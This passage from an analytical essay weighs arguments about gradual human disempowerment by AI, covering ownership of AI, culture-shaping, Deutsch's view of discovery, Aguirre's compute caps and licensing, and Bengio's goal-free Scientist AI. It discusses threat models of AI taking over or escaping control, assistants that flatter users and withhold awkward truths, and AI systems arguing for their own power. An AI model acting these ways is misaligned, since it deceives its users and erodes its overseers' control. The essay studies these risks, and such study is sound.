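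For people who own nothing, Davidson suggests that the state tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Everyone would then have an income that didn't depend on the government's generosity each year. In the invented country, replacing the 28 that workers lost would take a fund of 700 at an untaxed return of 4%, or three and a half years of the country's output. At 10%, which is conceivable in a fast-growing economy, it would take 280. A later government could still confiscate the fund. Workers would have the best chance of winning such a scheme while employers still needed them.

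Annual handouts would leave people with less power. Duvenaud compares the recipients of a fixed budget to baby birds, because food that goes to one is food another doesn't get. The government would have to decide whose way of life deserved support, and citizens would have reason to argue against one another's claims. He acknowledges that they might instead campaign together for a larger budget. But he thinks governments would restrict the right to protest if 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to exercise it, because the state could not function otherwise.

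### Who shapes what owners want

Owners with money can decide what gets made only if their wants are their own. Davidson expects AI to produce most culture but people to remain the paying audience. Some people will fall for products that exploit their weaknesses, as he says TikTok already does. He argues that these people will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy the people who are flourishing. An ideology hostile to human life might no longer ruin the groups that adopted it, but it would still have to appeal to customers with a strong instinct to stay alive.

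Kulveit thinks this borrows too much from economics, which usually takes consumers' preferences as given. Culture forms those preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture strongly influences what people want. His example is American political discussion on Twitter, where, he says, anonymous account holders in India and Pakistan influence Elon Musk's opinions even though he is more than ten million times richer. He gives no evidence for the size of the effect. Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, whereas Musk does not own the account holders. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that human ownership is little comfort, because people already produce clickbait for money and the owners would often be shareholders in companies competing to make more of it.

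Davidson's reply shows that some person profits from the persuasion, but not that the people being persuaded keep their agency, and most people would be among the persuaded. His point about status is stronger, but it works only if the harm is visible. People can see that a neighbour has become addicted to a feed, but they are less likely to notice that an AI adviser has spent ten years making a friend slightly less inclined to disagree with it.

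### The nominal head and the institution

Davidson finds it hardest to imagine how the people at the top would lose power. He pictures a few dozen people running the leading countries and AI companies, all with truthful AI assistants that would warn them if their rivalry was about to make them lose everything. Cooperation would be easier because there would be few of them and they would deal with one another repeatedly.

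Kulveit doesn't think institutions work like this even now. He says a president or chief executive often serves the organisation more than they control it. A government's AI systems could be loyal to the state as an institution, and officials would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. Or they could be loyal to one person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee their loss of control in the first case and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state would neglect the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit and colleagues had argued that incentives matter more than formal purposes once a state can do without its citizens, but that explains neglect of the public better than it explains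 how officials lose their own authority.

A co-author suggested that leaders might give up power knowingly. A ruler could accept a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI gains full control of his domain. Others would have to accept similar bargains to keep up with him. Cooperation might also fail because the parties cannot agree on how to divide the gains.

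Davidson also argues the other side, at least as persuasively. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models for sale. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and their political side, so companies stop offering assistants that tell the truth about awkward subjects, and eventually deceive themselves about what they are selling. Leaders never receive the warnings that were supposed to protect them. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, even assuming the technical problem of alignment had been solved. He still thought it unlikely, because employees would want accurate answers for their own use and because systems that are truthful where people can check them might well be truthful elsewhere. He also argues that slow problems leave time to respond with AI's help, so it makes sense to postpone most of the work.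 That assumes people will still have enough influence to respond when the problem becomes clear.

### How the British crown lost its power

Kulveit uses the British monarchy as an example of rulers who keep only their titles. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, descends from organisations that have collected customs since about the 13th century. The king once had a lot of say in the duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he no longer sets the rates or decides how to spend the money. Human owners of an automated economy might likewise officially own a great deal of income but have little say in how it is used.

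A commenter on Davidson's essay objected that kings did not give up their power peacefully. Charles I defied Parliament, and his opponents beheaded him. His son regained the throne on stricter terms. James II defied Parliament again and lost the crown to a successor who accepted much less power. The American colonies revolted over taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI. After that, the commenter argued, kings gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked because they feared for their lives. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the surrender of the rest, but gradual disempowerment is supposed to happen without such a takeover.

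The objection succeeds against part of the analogy. The monarchy shows that a legal title can long outlast the power that once came with it, so owning AI on paper is not enough to keep control. But it doesn't show that people lose power without a struggle. Parliament could threaten kings because they needed its taxes and could not count on their subjects' obedience. AI systems that don't seek power would not threaten their owners, who would have to lose control some other way, most plausibly by relying on systems they no longer understand. A second commenter noted that medieval kings had never been as powerful as their titles implied, because they depended on the nobles and landowners beneath them. If so, they had less power to lose than Kulveit's comparison suggests.

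The commenter who raised the revolts also acknowledged that persuasion played a smaller part. Most of the best writers were not aristocrats, and the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. AI systems could argue for their own power in the same way. But an automated culture would have abundant wit, which was scarce in the 18th century. Even if pro-human groups paid for only 1% of the AI systems that produce content, their arguments might be as appealing as the other side's, and readers could choose which they preferred.

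### A decline that need not be bad

Some critics accept that people would lose influence but deny that this would be a disaster. One reader of the paper compared humans to aristocrats during industrialisation, which reduced aristocrats' share of power but did not necessarily make them worse off individually, and greatly improved life for almost everyone else. Humans could decline in the same way relative to AI. They would own property, trade with AI systems that had different goals, and live much as retired people do on their savings. An individual today is already helpless against the combined strength of everyone else, but she doesn't live in fear because the law protects her. If AI systems can have experiences or interests, their gains would count as well.

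Other readers asked what would make such laws binding on systems far more capable than people, since chimpanzees could not have kept humans out of their forests by passing laws. They also asked what would happen if AI managed capital better than people and gradually came to own most of it. Duvenaud also gives a less favorable account of the English aristocracy, which he understands to have ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer.

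Duvenaud nevertheless expects a comfortable and perhaps long early period in which nobody has much reason to disempower people further. The danger comes later, when growth makes land or energy scarce. A family living comfortably on an acre might then look criminally wasteful to a society that could use the acre to run millions of artificial minds. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not go on collecting a small share of the wealth indefinitely, but he claims they would be very vulnerable.

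The comparison with aristocrats is about welfare: people would lose collective agency but could still be happy, which may be true. It also fits people who start with wealth. Retired people live on savings or on transfers that working voters support, and someone who entered an automated economy with neither would depend on the goodwill of others from the start.

### Control while adoption is slow

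In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their argument doesn't depend on people owning AI. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, so they expect it to transform the economy, but slowly, and they think most people will go on working while it does.

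Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains why slowness would help. AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, and a long series of steps separates a new capability from its use across society. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn how to work with them, and organisations and laws have to change. Each step gives people a chance to intervene. Many of the limits on AI also lie outside the software, so better software cannot remove them. A doctor who let a chatbot make her diagnoses would still face malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation. So Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first solving alignment, and they wrote in September 2025 that doing so didn't even seem particularly hard.

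Narayanan updated the argument in a 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who direct a machine that does the heavy lifting. In software engineering, he estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. Engineers still have to work out what customers need and understand the finished product well enough to answer for it. His team also found that the accuracy of AI agents rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and recognising their own mistakes, improved by only five or ten percentage points. Unreliable agents need supervision, which keeps people involved. Factories took 40 years to reorganise around electric power, and Narayanan expects the equivalent change for AI to take decades.

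If this is right, people with no capital keep the bargaining power that comes from being needed, at least for a few decades. But Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slow process, so slowness doesn't refute them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to use the time to adapt, while Kulveit and colleagues expect each institution to use it to replace a few more people. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI won't necessarily resemble earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, another reply, notes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions Tim Cook made as head of Apple. It raises the question of where people would go next, since they moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle.

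Narayanan and Kapoor accept several limits to their case. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they note that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who can do harm without first reorganising a company. They don't claim to know what will follow the world they describe, and compare predicting it to forecasting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They also acknowledge in the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves, and Narayanan makes the same exception in his keynote.

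## The case that only systems able to make discoveries threaten agency

Some writers think nearly all the danger comes from something like the self-improving AI that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an exception. They see an AI that does existing work, however much of it, as a machine like any other. In their view, people need to fear losing control only once machines can produce knowledge that nobody had before. If they are right, a society could automate nearly everything and stay in charge, as long as only humans made discoveries.

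No author appears to have set out this argument in full. Its parts come from people who disagree about a good deal else, and some of them would reject the conclusion. It has four steps:

1. Automation applies knowledge that people already have.
2. A system confined to that knowledge cannot form plans that its makers could not foresee or answer.
3. Whoever produces new knowledge sets the direction of events.
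4. So people keep their agency while discovery stays with them.

### Where automation stops

The AI researcher François Chollet gives a clear version of the first step in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, an undated essay probably written around 2022, judging by its examples. He divides AI into three kinds. Cognitive automation means putting human concepts and skills into software that does tasks people normally do. Programmers can write the rules by hand or fit a model to many labelled examples. The fitted model works like a database that also returns points between the ones it learned from. Cognitive assistance uses the same technology to help a person understand and decide, as when a company builds an image generator into a design program. Cognitive autonomy would be an artificial mind that set its own goals and adapted to situations its makers had never imagined.

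Chollet compares automation to a cartoon character, which can appear in any number of very realistic scenes but can do nothing in a scene the animators never drew. He thought driverless cars showed how expensive this approach can be. Companies had spent about $100 billion over ten years, roughly half the inflation-adjusted cost of the Apollo programme, and had cars that could handle only a controlled subset of driving situations. Chollet also uses "autonomy" to mean much more than the ability to work without a person approving each step. Amazon's purchasing agents can do much of their work without such approval, but they have no autonomy in his sense.

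The physicist David Deutsch distinguishes AI systems by whether they can create new explanations. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people create all new knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. Choosing among existing guesses is not enough, because something must produce the new ones. Deutsch argues that chess programs don't produce new explanations, and that every improvement since Alan Turing designed the first program in 1948 has come from restricting the search more tightly to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. A creative mind could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent another game. Deutsch reserves the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for machines that could do that.

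Doing something new does not necessarily involve discovery. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch describes a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest, steering around trees in a pattern it has never met before. He credits a sophisticated inherited program that would make another wolf do the same in the same place. By this standard, a machine could handle any number of new situations without discovering anything, so good performance alone can't refute the claim that current AI only automates.

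The claim looks weak, though, as a description of the best systems in late 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane, which is hard to dismiss as mere calculation. Deutsch in particular can't treat mathematics as a special case, because he insists in Naval's *Deutsch Files III* that people create knowledge in mathematics just as they do in physics or psychology. He could point out that people, not the model, came up with the problem. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test to him in which a future model solves quantum gravity and explains why it picked that problem and how it got the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. But even if some machines can make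 discoveries, others could be limited to applying what people know, and the rest of the argument is about whether those would leave human agency intact.

The thinkers whose ideas support this argument mostly don't share the fear behind it. Chollet called autonomous minds science fiction for the foreseeable future. Deutsch expects AGI one day and welcomes it. He thinks such minds would be dangerous "exactly as humans are", and that people should therefore give them full rights and a place in an open society. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says the most plausible AGI disaster is a slave revolt, which people would cause by forcing thinking beings to work for them. He would presumably oppose rules that kept AGI from making discoveries, even though his ideas, more than anyone's, support the view that discovery is the decisive power.

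How soon people expect AGI also doesn't reliably predict how much they fear it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, doubts that larger language models will produce real intelligence, yet he asks how people could keep power forever over entities more capable than themselves. Demis Hassabis, who started the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, says in Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* that he expects AGI within two to three years, and he wants it because it could make discoveries.

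### Known methods at speed and scale

Popper argued that discoveries cannot be predicted, because anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. So the makers of a machine that really discovers things cannot list its ideas in advance. Deutsch similarly argues that, without running an AGI, nobody could prove from its starting state what it would never think.

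A confined machine, by contrast, would eventually get stuck. Deutsch asks Pinker to imagine that engineers in 1900 had built a machine to find ways of generating as much electricity as people would want in 2000. They would have limited it to the kinds of knowledge that seemed relevant. Hardly anyone had explored the properties of uranium, so the machine could not have considered them and would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch thinks every line of research eventually moves beyond the subjects it was expected to involve. People who could think about uranium would always be able to pursue ideas that the machine could not.

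However, even if discovery makes a system unpredictable, it doesn't follow that a system unable to make discoveries is predictable. Deutsch grants that an ordinary AI's choices are hard to predict without running it. The makers of a chess program, for example, know every rule of the game and the program's exact goal, yet they can neither foresee its moves nor counter them.

The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights*, from a blog that draws heavily on Deutsch, replies that chess and Go are unusual. The program AlphaZero could play itself a billion times with a clear result after each game, and almost nothing in real life works like that. Patel raised the same point with Deutsch, asking whether a nearly blank network trained on financial history might work out for itself how to make a trillion dollars. Deutsch thought that kind of learning was possible in chess but not in the economy. A better reply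 is that people can foresee the *kind* of thing a chess program will do even when they can't foresee the move. They know it will never act outside the game, so they can defend themselves somewhere it can't operate.

That reply still conflates foresight with the ability to respond. Suppose a court can hear 200 debt cases a week, and a lender's software starts filing 2,000, all correct and on forms any clerk would recognise. After a year the backlog is 93,600 cases, and the court would need another nine years to clear it even if the filings stopped. Everybody involved understands exactly what the software is doing. Mass surveillance is a worse case. Police forces have long known how to follow a suspect and read his letters, but doing it to everyone would have taken too many officers. Software that removed that constraint would need no new idea, and the people under surveillance might foresee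 all of it and be unable to do anything about it.

A confined system might also know more than any of its makers. In Tsvi's *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram about how soon AGI will arrive, Abram considers the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion people could reach by combining things they already know. A system that approached it would beat all human experts at questions that depend on expertise, even without the creativity that Tsvi thinks language models lack. Abram suggests that such a system would arguably already be quite dangerous. Both accepted at the time that language models did badly on novel problems. That has since become harder to maintain, but Abram's point doesn't depend on it. No expert knows more than a small part of chemistry, law and finance, so a plan that combined all three could surprise every one of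 them.

Deutsch's best answer is that people can use the same machines. He calls it a fallacy to think AGIs would be uniquely dangerous because they would run on ever better hardware, since the same technology can speed up human thinking. He also holds that a human brain can think anything an AGI can, given enough time and memory. If people can keep up with AGI, they can more easily keep up with lesser programs. The court, for example, could buy its own software and clear the backlog in an afternoon.

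It could, but then software would be deciding the cases, or at least which of them a judge looked at, which is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The answer also assumes that the people under pressure can get comparable machines. A court might find the budget, but a dissident will not get to use the police force's data centre. The second step therefore supports only a fairly modest claim, that people could in principle work out a response to anything a confined system does, though they may lack the time, money or authority to carry it out.

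### Losing out to inventors, and no longer being needed

Deutsch comes closest to the claim that new knowledge sets the direction of events when he tells Patel that creativity produces most of the value in an economy. Someone had the idea that people would like smartphones when most others thought it wouldn't work, and Deutsch thinks no AI short of an AGI could have had that idea. A machine that searches for complicated trades can make its owner rich, but he credits the person who thought of searching for them. He compares this to inventing the paperclip, where nearly all of the fortune would come from the idea rather than the wire.

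This claim is about where wealth comes from, which is a separate question from who holds power. In Deutsch's own example of uranium, physicists found out how to split the atom, but presidents and generals decided what to do with the bomb. Discoverers change what is possible, but whoever has the money, the army or the votes usually chooses among the possibilities. A group can lose its money, army or votes even if nobody invents anything it fails to match.

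People can lose agency because they are no longer needed, even if the machines that replace them discover nothing. The Deep Dish recalls that nine people in ten used to farm and that a tiny proportion now grow the food. Tractors and harvesters did known work with fewer people, so landowners stopped needing most of their workers. The blog's author has lost most of his fear of superintelligent AI, but he still expects the next wave of automation to follow that course. He describes a family doctor who has become a figurehead for a medical AI. The doctor still earns the qualification and keeps his job and title, so that there is someone to sue for malpractice, but the AI makes the judgements, and it need not know any medicine that isn't in the textbooks.

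The same essay attributes to researchers at Anthropic the view that current methods could automate all white-collar work within five years, even if progress stopped. In this scenario, people would be left doing the physical tasks while software told them through an earpiece which object to pick up. The author doubts that this will happen so fast or so completely. The scenario is still useful for separating the two powers, because most people take orders from a program even though discovery has stopped.

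Farm labourers lost their role more than their power. In many countries they got the vote while their share of the workforce was shrinking, and their children found other jobs. Defenders of the discovery argument can argue that displaced farm workers remained useful because other people kept inventing things, and every new industry needed staff. On this view, people are unneeded only until human discovery creates new work for them. The Deep Dish likewise expects people to move to whatever work they still do better than machines, though it adds that the agricultural and industrial revolutions both made life worse before they made it better.

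I think this is the strongest argument for the third step, but it assumes that new industries need human workers, which was true in the past for reasons that may not last. A car factory in 1920 needed people because machines could not do most of the work. If broad automation arrives, the founders of a new industry can use machines for the work from the first day, even if a person came up with the idea. Human discoveries would then keep creating products and wealth without creating much need for people.

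### Most people discover nothing

In the first three steps of the argument, "people" could mean a few thousand scientists and inventors, but in the conclusion it has to mean nearly everybody. In a research company with 1,000 staff, ten might have the ideas while the other 990 build equipment, keep accounts and run the laboratories. If the company automates nine tenths of those 990 jobs, humans still make every discovery, but 891 people have lost whatever influence they had because the company needed them. Savings, votes or legal rights may still protect their agency, but the ten researchers' monopoly on ideas does not.

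Deutsch would dispute that the other 990 discover nothing. He describes children as full of creative ideas, because a child learning to speak has to guess what adults mean and correct the guesses, since nobody can give her the meanings directly. Tsvi similarly argues that a child works out for herself what a chair is and only later attaches the word to it. Tsvi calls such ideas originary, meaning that the thinker is their source even if millions of others have had them before. On this view everyone creates knowledge all the time, so an argument that bases agency on creativity applies to everyone.

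On the broader view, however, agency rests on the everyday guessing and correcting by which a person learns to judge a supplier or find an error in the accounts. A ban on machines that produce knowledge new to the world would do nothing to preserve this, because ordinary automation can take it away using methods that have been documented for decades. If the broader view is right, the discovery argument supports the claim it was meant to answer, that ordinary automation can erode agency.

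Deutsch's own account of prehistory also weakens the case. He argues that early humans could think creatively and used this ability to learn language and complicated crafts, but that almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. He blames cultures that trained children to dread anything new, until adults wanted only to avoid punishment and collect rewards. His evidence is the long stagnation itself, and his claims about these people's inner lives are speculation. If he is right, humans had very little freedom even when they had no rival in discovery.

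He could answer that they had kept the capacity but lost the practice, and that people must keep discovering to stay free. But in his account, oppression caused the lack of discovery. He tells Pinker that things eventually changed because of the Enlightenment's "traditions of criticism", the habits and institutions that let people challenge ideas and rulers without tearing society apart. These traditions would still matter if machines never discovered anything, and they could still decay.

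On a more defensible reading, scientists' ability to make discoveries is a kind of insurance. Most people have never developed a vaccine, but they are safer because somebody can. Similarly, everyone benefits if scientists can still out-think machines, because society can then recover if automation goes wrong. This protection is real but indirect. It works only if the scientists act on other people's behalf, or if other people can make them. The scientists also depend on whoever owns the automated economy for their salaries and computers.

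### Sudden and slow losses of control

A machine may need to make discoveries to take control suddenly and permanently, but not to erode human control gradually. This narrower claim is much easier to defend. The two cases differ in whether people resist. A system that tried to seize power against people's will would face opponents who noticed, changed their defences and tried things nobody had planned for. To keep winning, it would have to solve problems its makers had never given it. Deutsch's uranium example suggests that a confined system would eventually meet a problem it couldn't solve, and he adds that forcing a mind to direct its creativity at a single obsession makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties.

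Some people who write about catastrophic risk add that the machine must be able to build on its own discoveries. When it met a problem it couldn't solve, it would have to work out what it needed to learn, design and run the research, apply the result and go on to the next problem. As long as a person has to understand each finding and decide where to look next, research moves at roughly human speed and people can stop it. Once the machine can do both itself, it no longer has to wait for them. A program that printed random text would eventually print an important proof, but the people who picked it out would deserve the credit. On this view, language models that depend on human selection work the same way, though far better.

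Slow loss of agency involves no such contest. The retailer is glad to save money by automating the clerk's job, and its customers get their goods sooner. When the machine runs into difficulty, people solve the problem for it by rewriting the rules, retraining the staff or redesigning the forms. A system that could never have overcome an institution's resistance can end up running most of it because people keep adapting the institution to the system.

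The ability to make discoveries may not be enough for a sudden takeover. Deutsch and Pinker agree that the physical world would still slow a fast-thinking machine, because a clinical trial takes as long as the patients take to recover and better hardware requires experiments. Deutsch considers runaway self-improvement one of the least plausible parts of the disaster scenario. Discovery therefore looks like one requirement among several. But the need for experiments is little guide to how quickly a machine might advance in work that requires few of them, such as mathematics or software.

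AI might threaten agency without making discoveries itself. A small group of people could supply the new ideas and leave surveillance, propaganda and policing to obedient software. Most of the population would then lose control to the software quickly, perhaps permanently, even though it had made no discoveries. Hendrycks and colleagues also count the deliberate release of a dangerous agent among their fast routes to losing control. Such an agent could do enormous damage with known methods before anyone adapted, though survivors able to learn from the attack would have some chance of recovering. Abram thinks language models might stay worse than people at some basic things and still be good enough at AI research to take over fixing their own shortcomings. If so, developers could move from confined systems to self-improving ones without noticing.

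A gradual loss of agency can become as hard to reverse as a sudden one, since people who have forgotten how to run a system can't simply take it back, but it leaves more time to notice. A society that kept machines out of discovery might therefore protect itself against the worst sudden outcomes, but it would still have to decide what to do about automation in retail, courts and family medicine.

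## The case for limiting what AI systems can do

Two of the most detailed proposals for limiting AI would still allow machines to make discoveries, which suggests that discovery is not the only machine power worth fearing. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would stop companies from combining three abilities in one system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would build machines that make discoveries but have no goals and take no actions. Both expect AI to speed up research in medicine and other sciences.

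The idea that useful AI need not be a general agent is older than either proposal. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the researcher Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of AI services could match the abilities of the single system, with broad abilities and its own goals, that many early writers on AI risk had imagined. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating documents or designing circuits, with limited time and resources. Some services could develop new ones, so AI research could accelerate without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler called this model Comprehensive AI Services. It was partly a forecast, and the leading companies have since put much of their effort into general-purpose models. Aguirre still cites it as a way to get general abilities without a general agent.

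### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) divides artificial general intelligence into autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive work). He argues that only humans combine all three at a high level, and that a machine that did the same would let companies replace people wholesale. He wants governments to prevent "full" AGI and the superintelligence that might follow it. He defines full AGI as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts.

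Aguirre starts from the problem of predictability. A chess program will only play chess, but even the makers of a general-purpose model can't foresee what kinds of things it will do. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text, and it developed abilities they had neither intended nor predicted. Autonomy makes this unpredictability more dangerous because the system acts before anyone has looked at the result, and high intelligence makes the result harder to check. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else suddenly works a hundred times faster, and he compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors.

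Aguirre supports the comparison with Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he states roughly as the rule that a controller needs as many controls as the system has ways to vary. The law supports his argument less than he suggests, because people seldom want to control everything about a system. A taxi passenger, for example, chooses the destination but doesn't control the engine. But she would notice if the driver took her to the wrong town, and Aguirre's real worry is that nobody would notice an AI system's equivalent mistake in time.

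Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for systems that people can control and that lack at least one of the three properties. According to *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay Keep The Future Human, the least worrying systems have only one. An auction bot has autonomy, a small language model has generality, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, has great ability in one narrow field. Systems with two properties are more useful but riskier. An "oracle" might answer hard questions on any subject but take no action, while a personal assistant of modest ability might run many kinds of errands by itself. Aguirre compares such tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but not in the way a pet tiger is.

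Aguirre also admits that the properties are hard to separate, since pushing one of them very far tends to increase the others. A general and highly capable model may be easy to turn into an agent, so his definition of strong autonomy includes any system that someone could easily adapt to carry out many-step tasks. By that definition, the language models behind the purchasing and research agents of late 2026 probably have both strong autonomy and generality. In 2025 he listed OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as an example of strong intelligence. He still wrote as if governments could act before systems with all three properties arrived, but his rules might now restrict products that people already use.

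### Four measures and their figures

Aguirre measures computing in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The leading models of early 2025 took about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP to train. His four measures are:

1. Companies would report the computing they use to train and run any model above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP per second. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips run at that speed, and they would take nearly four months to perform 10^25 operations.
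2. Governments would cap the total computing that goes into any model's output at 10^27 FLOP and its running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second. In March 2025 no trained system had reached the first figure.
3. Companies that build or run systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they pay for harm even if nobody proves them at fault. Everyone responsible for the system would share the liability, and grossly negligent executives could face criminal charges. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive, small or provably safe.
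4. Regulators would license systems in tiers. A system strong in one property might need a safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough, before release. A system strong in two would also need registration before training and independent audits. A system strong in all three would need approval before training and an off switch that nobody can remove. Anything above the caps would be illegal until governments agreed to raise them.

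The effect of the speed cap depends on the work. Aguirre estimates very roughly that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test, and that a competent person needs 10 to 100 seconds for the same puzzle. Matching a person's pace would therefore take about 10^20 FLOP per second, which is the cap. But by his figures GPT-4 needed only about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second to write as fast as a person thinks, so a system under the cap could write such text tens of thousands of times faster. Answering customers' complaints is much closer to ordinary writing than to solving hard puzzles, so the cap would barely affect it.

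Aguirre concedes most of this. He calls a computing limit a blunt tool and doubts that it would stop an AGI capable of disrupting society unless governments set it quite low. He relies on computing limits mainly to prevent superintelligence, and on liability and licensing to steer companies away from AGI.

### Bengio's machine without goals

Bengio worries most about AI systems that have goals, because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off. In *AI Scientists* (2023), he proposed that developers avoid this problem by modeling AI on a theoretical physicist who never performs an experiment. The system would read the scientific literature and other data and write theories to explain them. It would have no goals, so nobody would have to work out how to give it the right ones. He also suggested that governments ban powerful autonomous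 systems that act in the world unless somebody proves them safe.

The system would keep many theories in play at once and weigh them by Bayesian inference, a method for updating beliefs on evidence. To answer a question, it would average over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

A theory gets more weight if it is short and fits the data well. Suppose two theories explain everything known about a drug equally well and have equal weight. One implies a 40% risk of liver damage and the other a 2% risk. The system would average the two risks and output 21%, whereas an ordinary neural network might output 2% with high confidence, based on only one of the theories.

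In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a research plan called Scientist AI. They argue that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals, and "affordances" (the actions open to it), so removing any one should prevent most such dangers. Scientist AI would have no goals, its only action would be to give probabilities, and it would keep no memory from one question to the next.

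It could still do research. It would work out which experiment was most likely to distinguish between its competing theories, and people would run the experiment and add the result to the data. It could also act as a guardrail for another AI system, estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

This proposal conflicts with Deutsch's view of creativity. He would give the rights of people to machines that create new explanations, so he would presumably doubt that anyone could build such a machine without aims of its own. Bengio and his co-authors reply that a scientist can explain how an agent behaves without sharing its goals. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as evidence that science can advance without agents. AlphaFold is a real example, but predicting a protein's shape falls far short of proposing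 a new theory of biology. They also acknowledged in early 2025 that nobody had tried their proposed algorithms at the scale of leading AI models.

In their newest work, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the possibility that goals emerge by accident. They would separate facts from claims in the training data. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that announces its product is safe. The data would record only that the company said so, and the system would have to judge the product's safety from all the evidence. Developers would also never reward the system for what happens after people use its predictions, so training would give it no reason to steer events.

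The paper's main result puts a ceiling on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The paper groups possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and the paper gives no measured ones. It argues that R and C should be small but doesn't offer a finished method for separating facts from claims. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a review of safety methods, aptly describes Scientist AI as a bet that growing ability can go into explanation instead of open-ended agency.

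Even if the bet succeeds, the result covers only the predictor, not misuse, honest mistakes, the safety of agents that people build around the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. Building such an agent could be simple. The 2025 paper explains that a user could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answers and feed the results back in. Bengio and his colleagues therefore want laws and treaties as well as a better design.

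### How the proposals conflict

The proposed limits differ in which systems they would allow. Suppose one system pays every invoice in a country by established accounting rules without asking anyone, and another proposes a new class of antibiotics but can't act. A ban on discovery would forbid only the antibiotic system. Bengio's 2023 rule would allow that system but might forbid the invoice system until somebody proved it safe. Aguirre would probably allow both with some supervision, since the invoice system is narrow and the antibiotic system is passive.

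The proposals also differ on computing power. The 2025 paper on Scientist AI predicts that more computing power will make the system more accurate and therefore safer. Aguirre's caps would apply to every model, including passive ones, so a very large Scientist AI would be illegal. The Scientist AI paper also presents the system as a possible way to help researchers build superintelligence more safely, whereas Aguirre wants nobody to build superintelligence unless humanity as a whole has deliberately decided to.

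A government that chose the wrong limit could do serious harm. If the danger comes from AI systems having goals, a ban on discovery would prevent new medicines and leave goal-seeking software in place. A ban on autonomy would be the wrong choice if new knowledge is what gives a machine power over events, because people would be left choosing among theories that they hadn't produced and might not understand. Anyone with access to the machine would also have access to its discoveries. The 2025 paper itself lists designing biological weapons and writing targeted propaganda among the possible misuses of Scientist AI.

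### Which losses each limit would prevent

Broad automation could cost people their income from work, the political leverage they have because others need them, and the skills they keep up by practising. People also fear a sudden loss of control to AI. The table compares limits on what AI systems can do with a simpler option, a law that reserves certain areas of work for people. Aguirre supports something close to this for judicial matters and decisions about life and death. Another option is to cap the accuracy of AI advice, mainly to protect people's skills.

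| Limit on | Income | Political leverage | Skill | Sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Partial: firms must pay people to approve the work, but perhaps only a few | Partial: those who approve can refuse, but those they replaced cannot | Partial: approving work gives less practice than doing it | Strong: a system that needs approval cannot easily carry out a plan against people's wishes |
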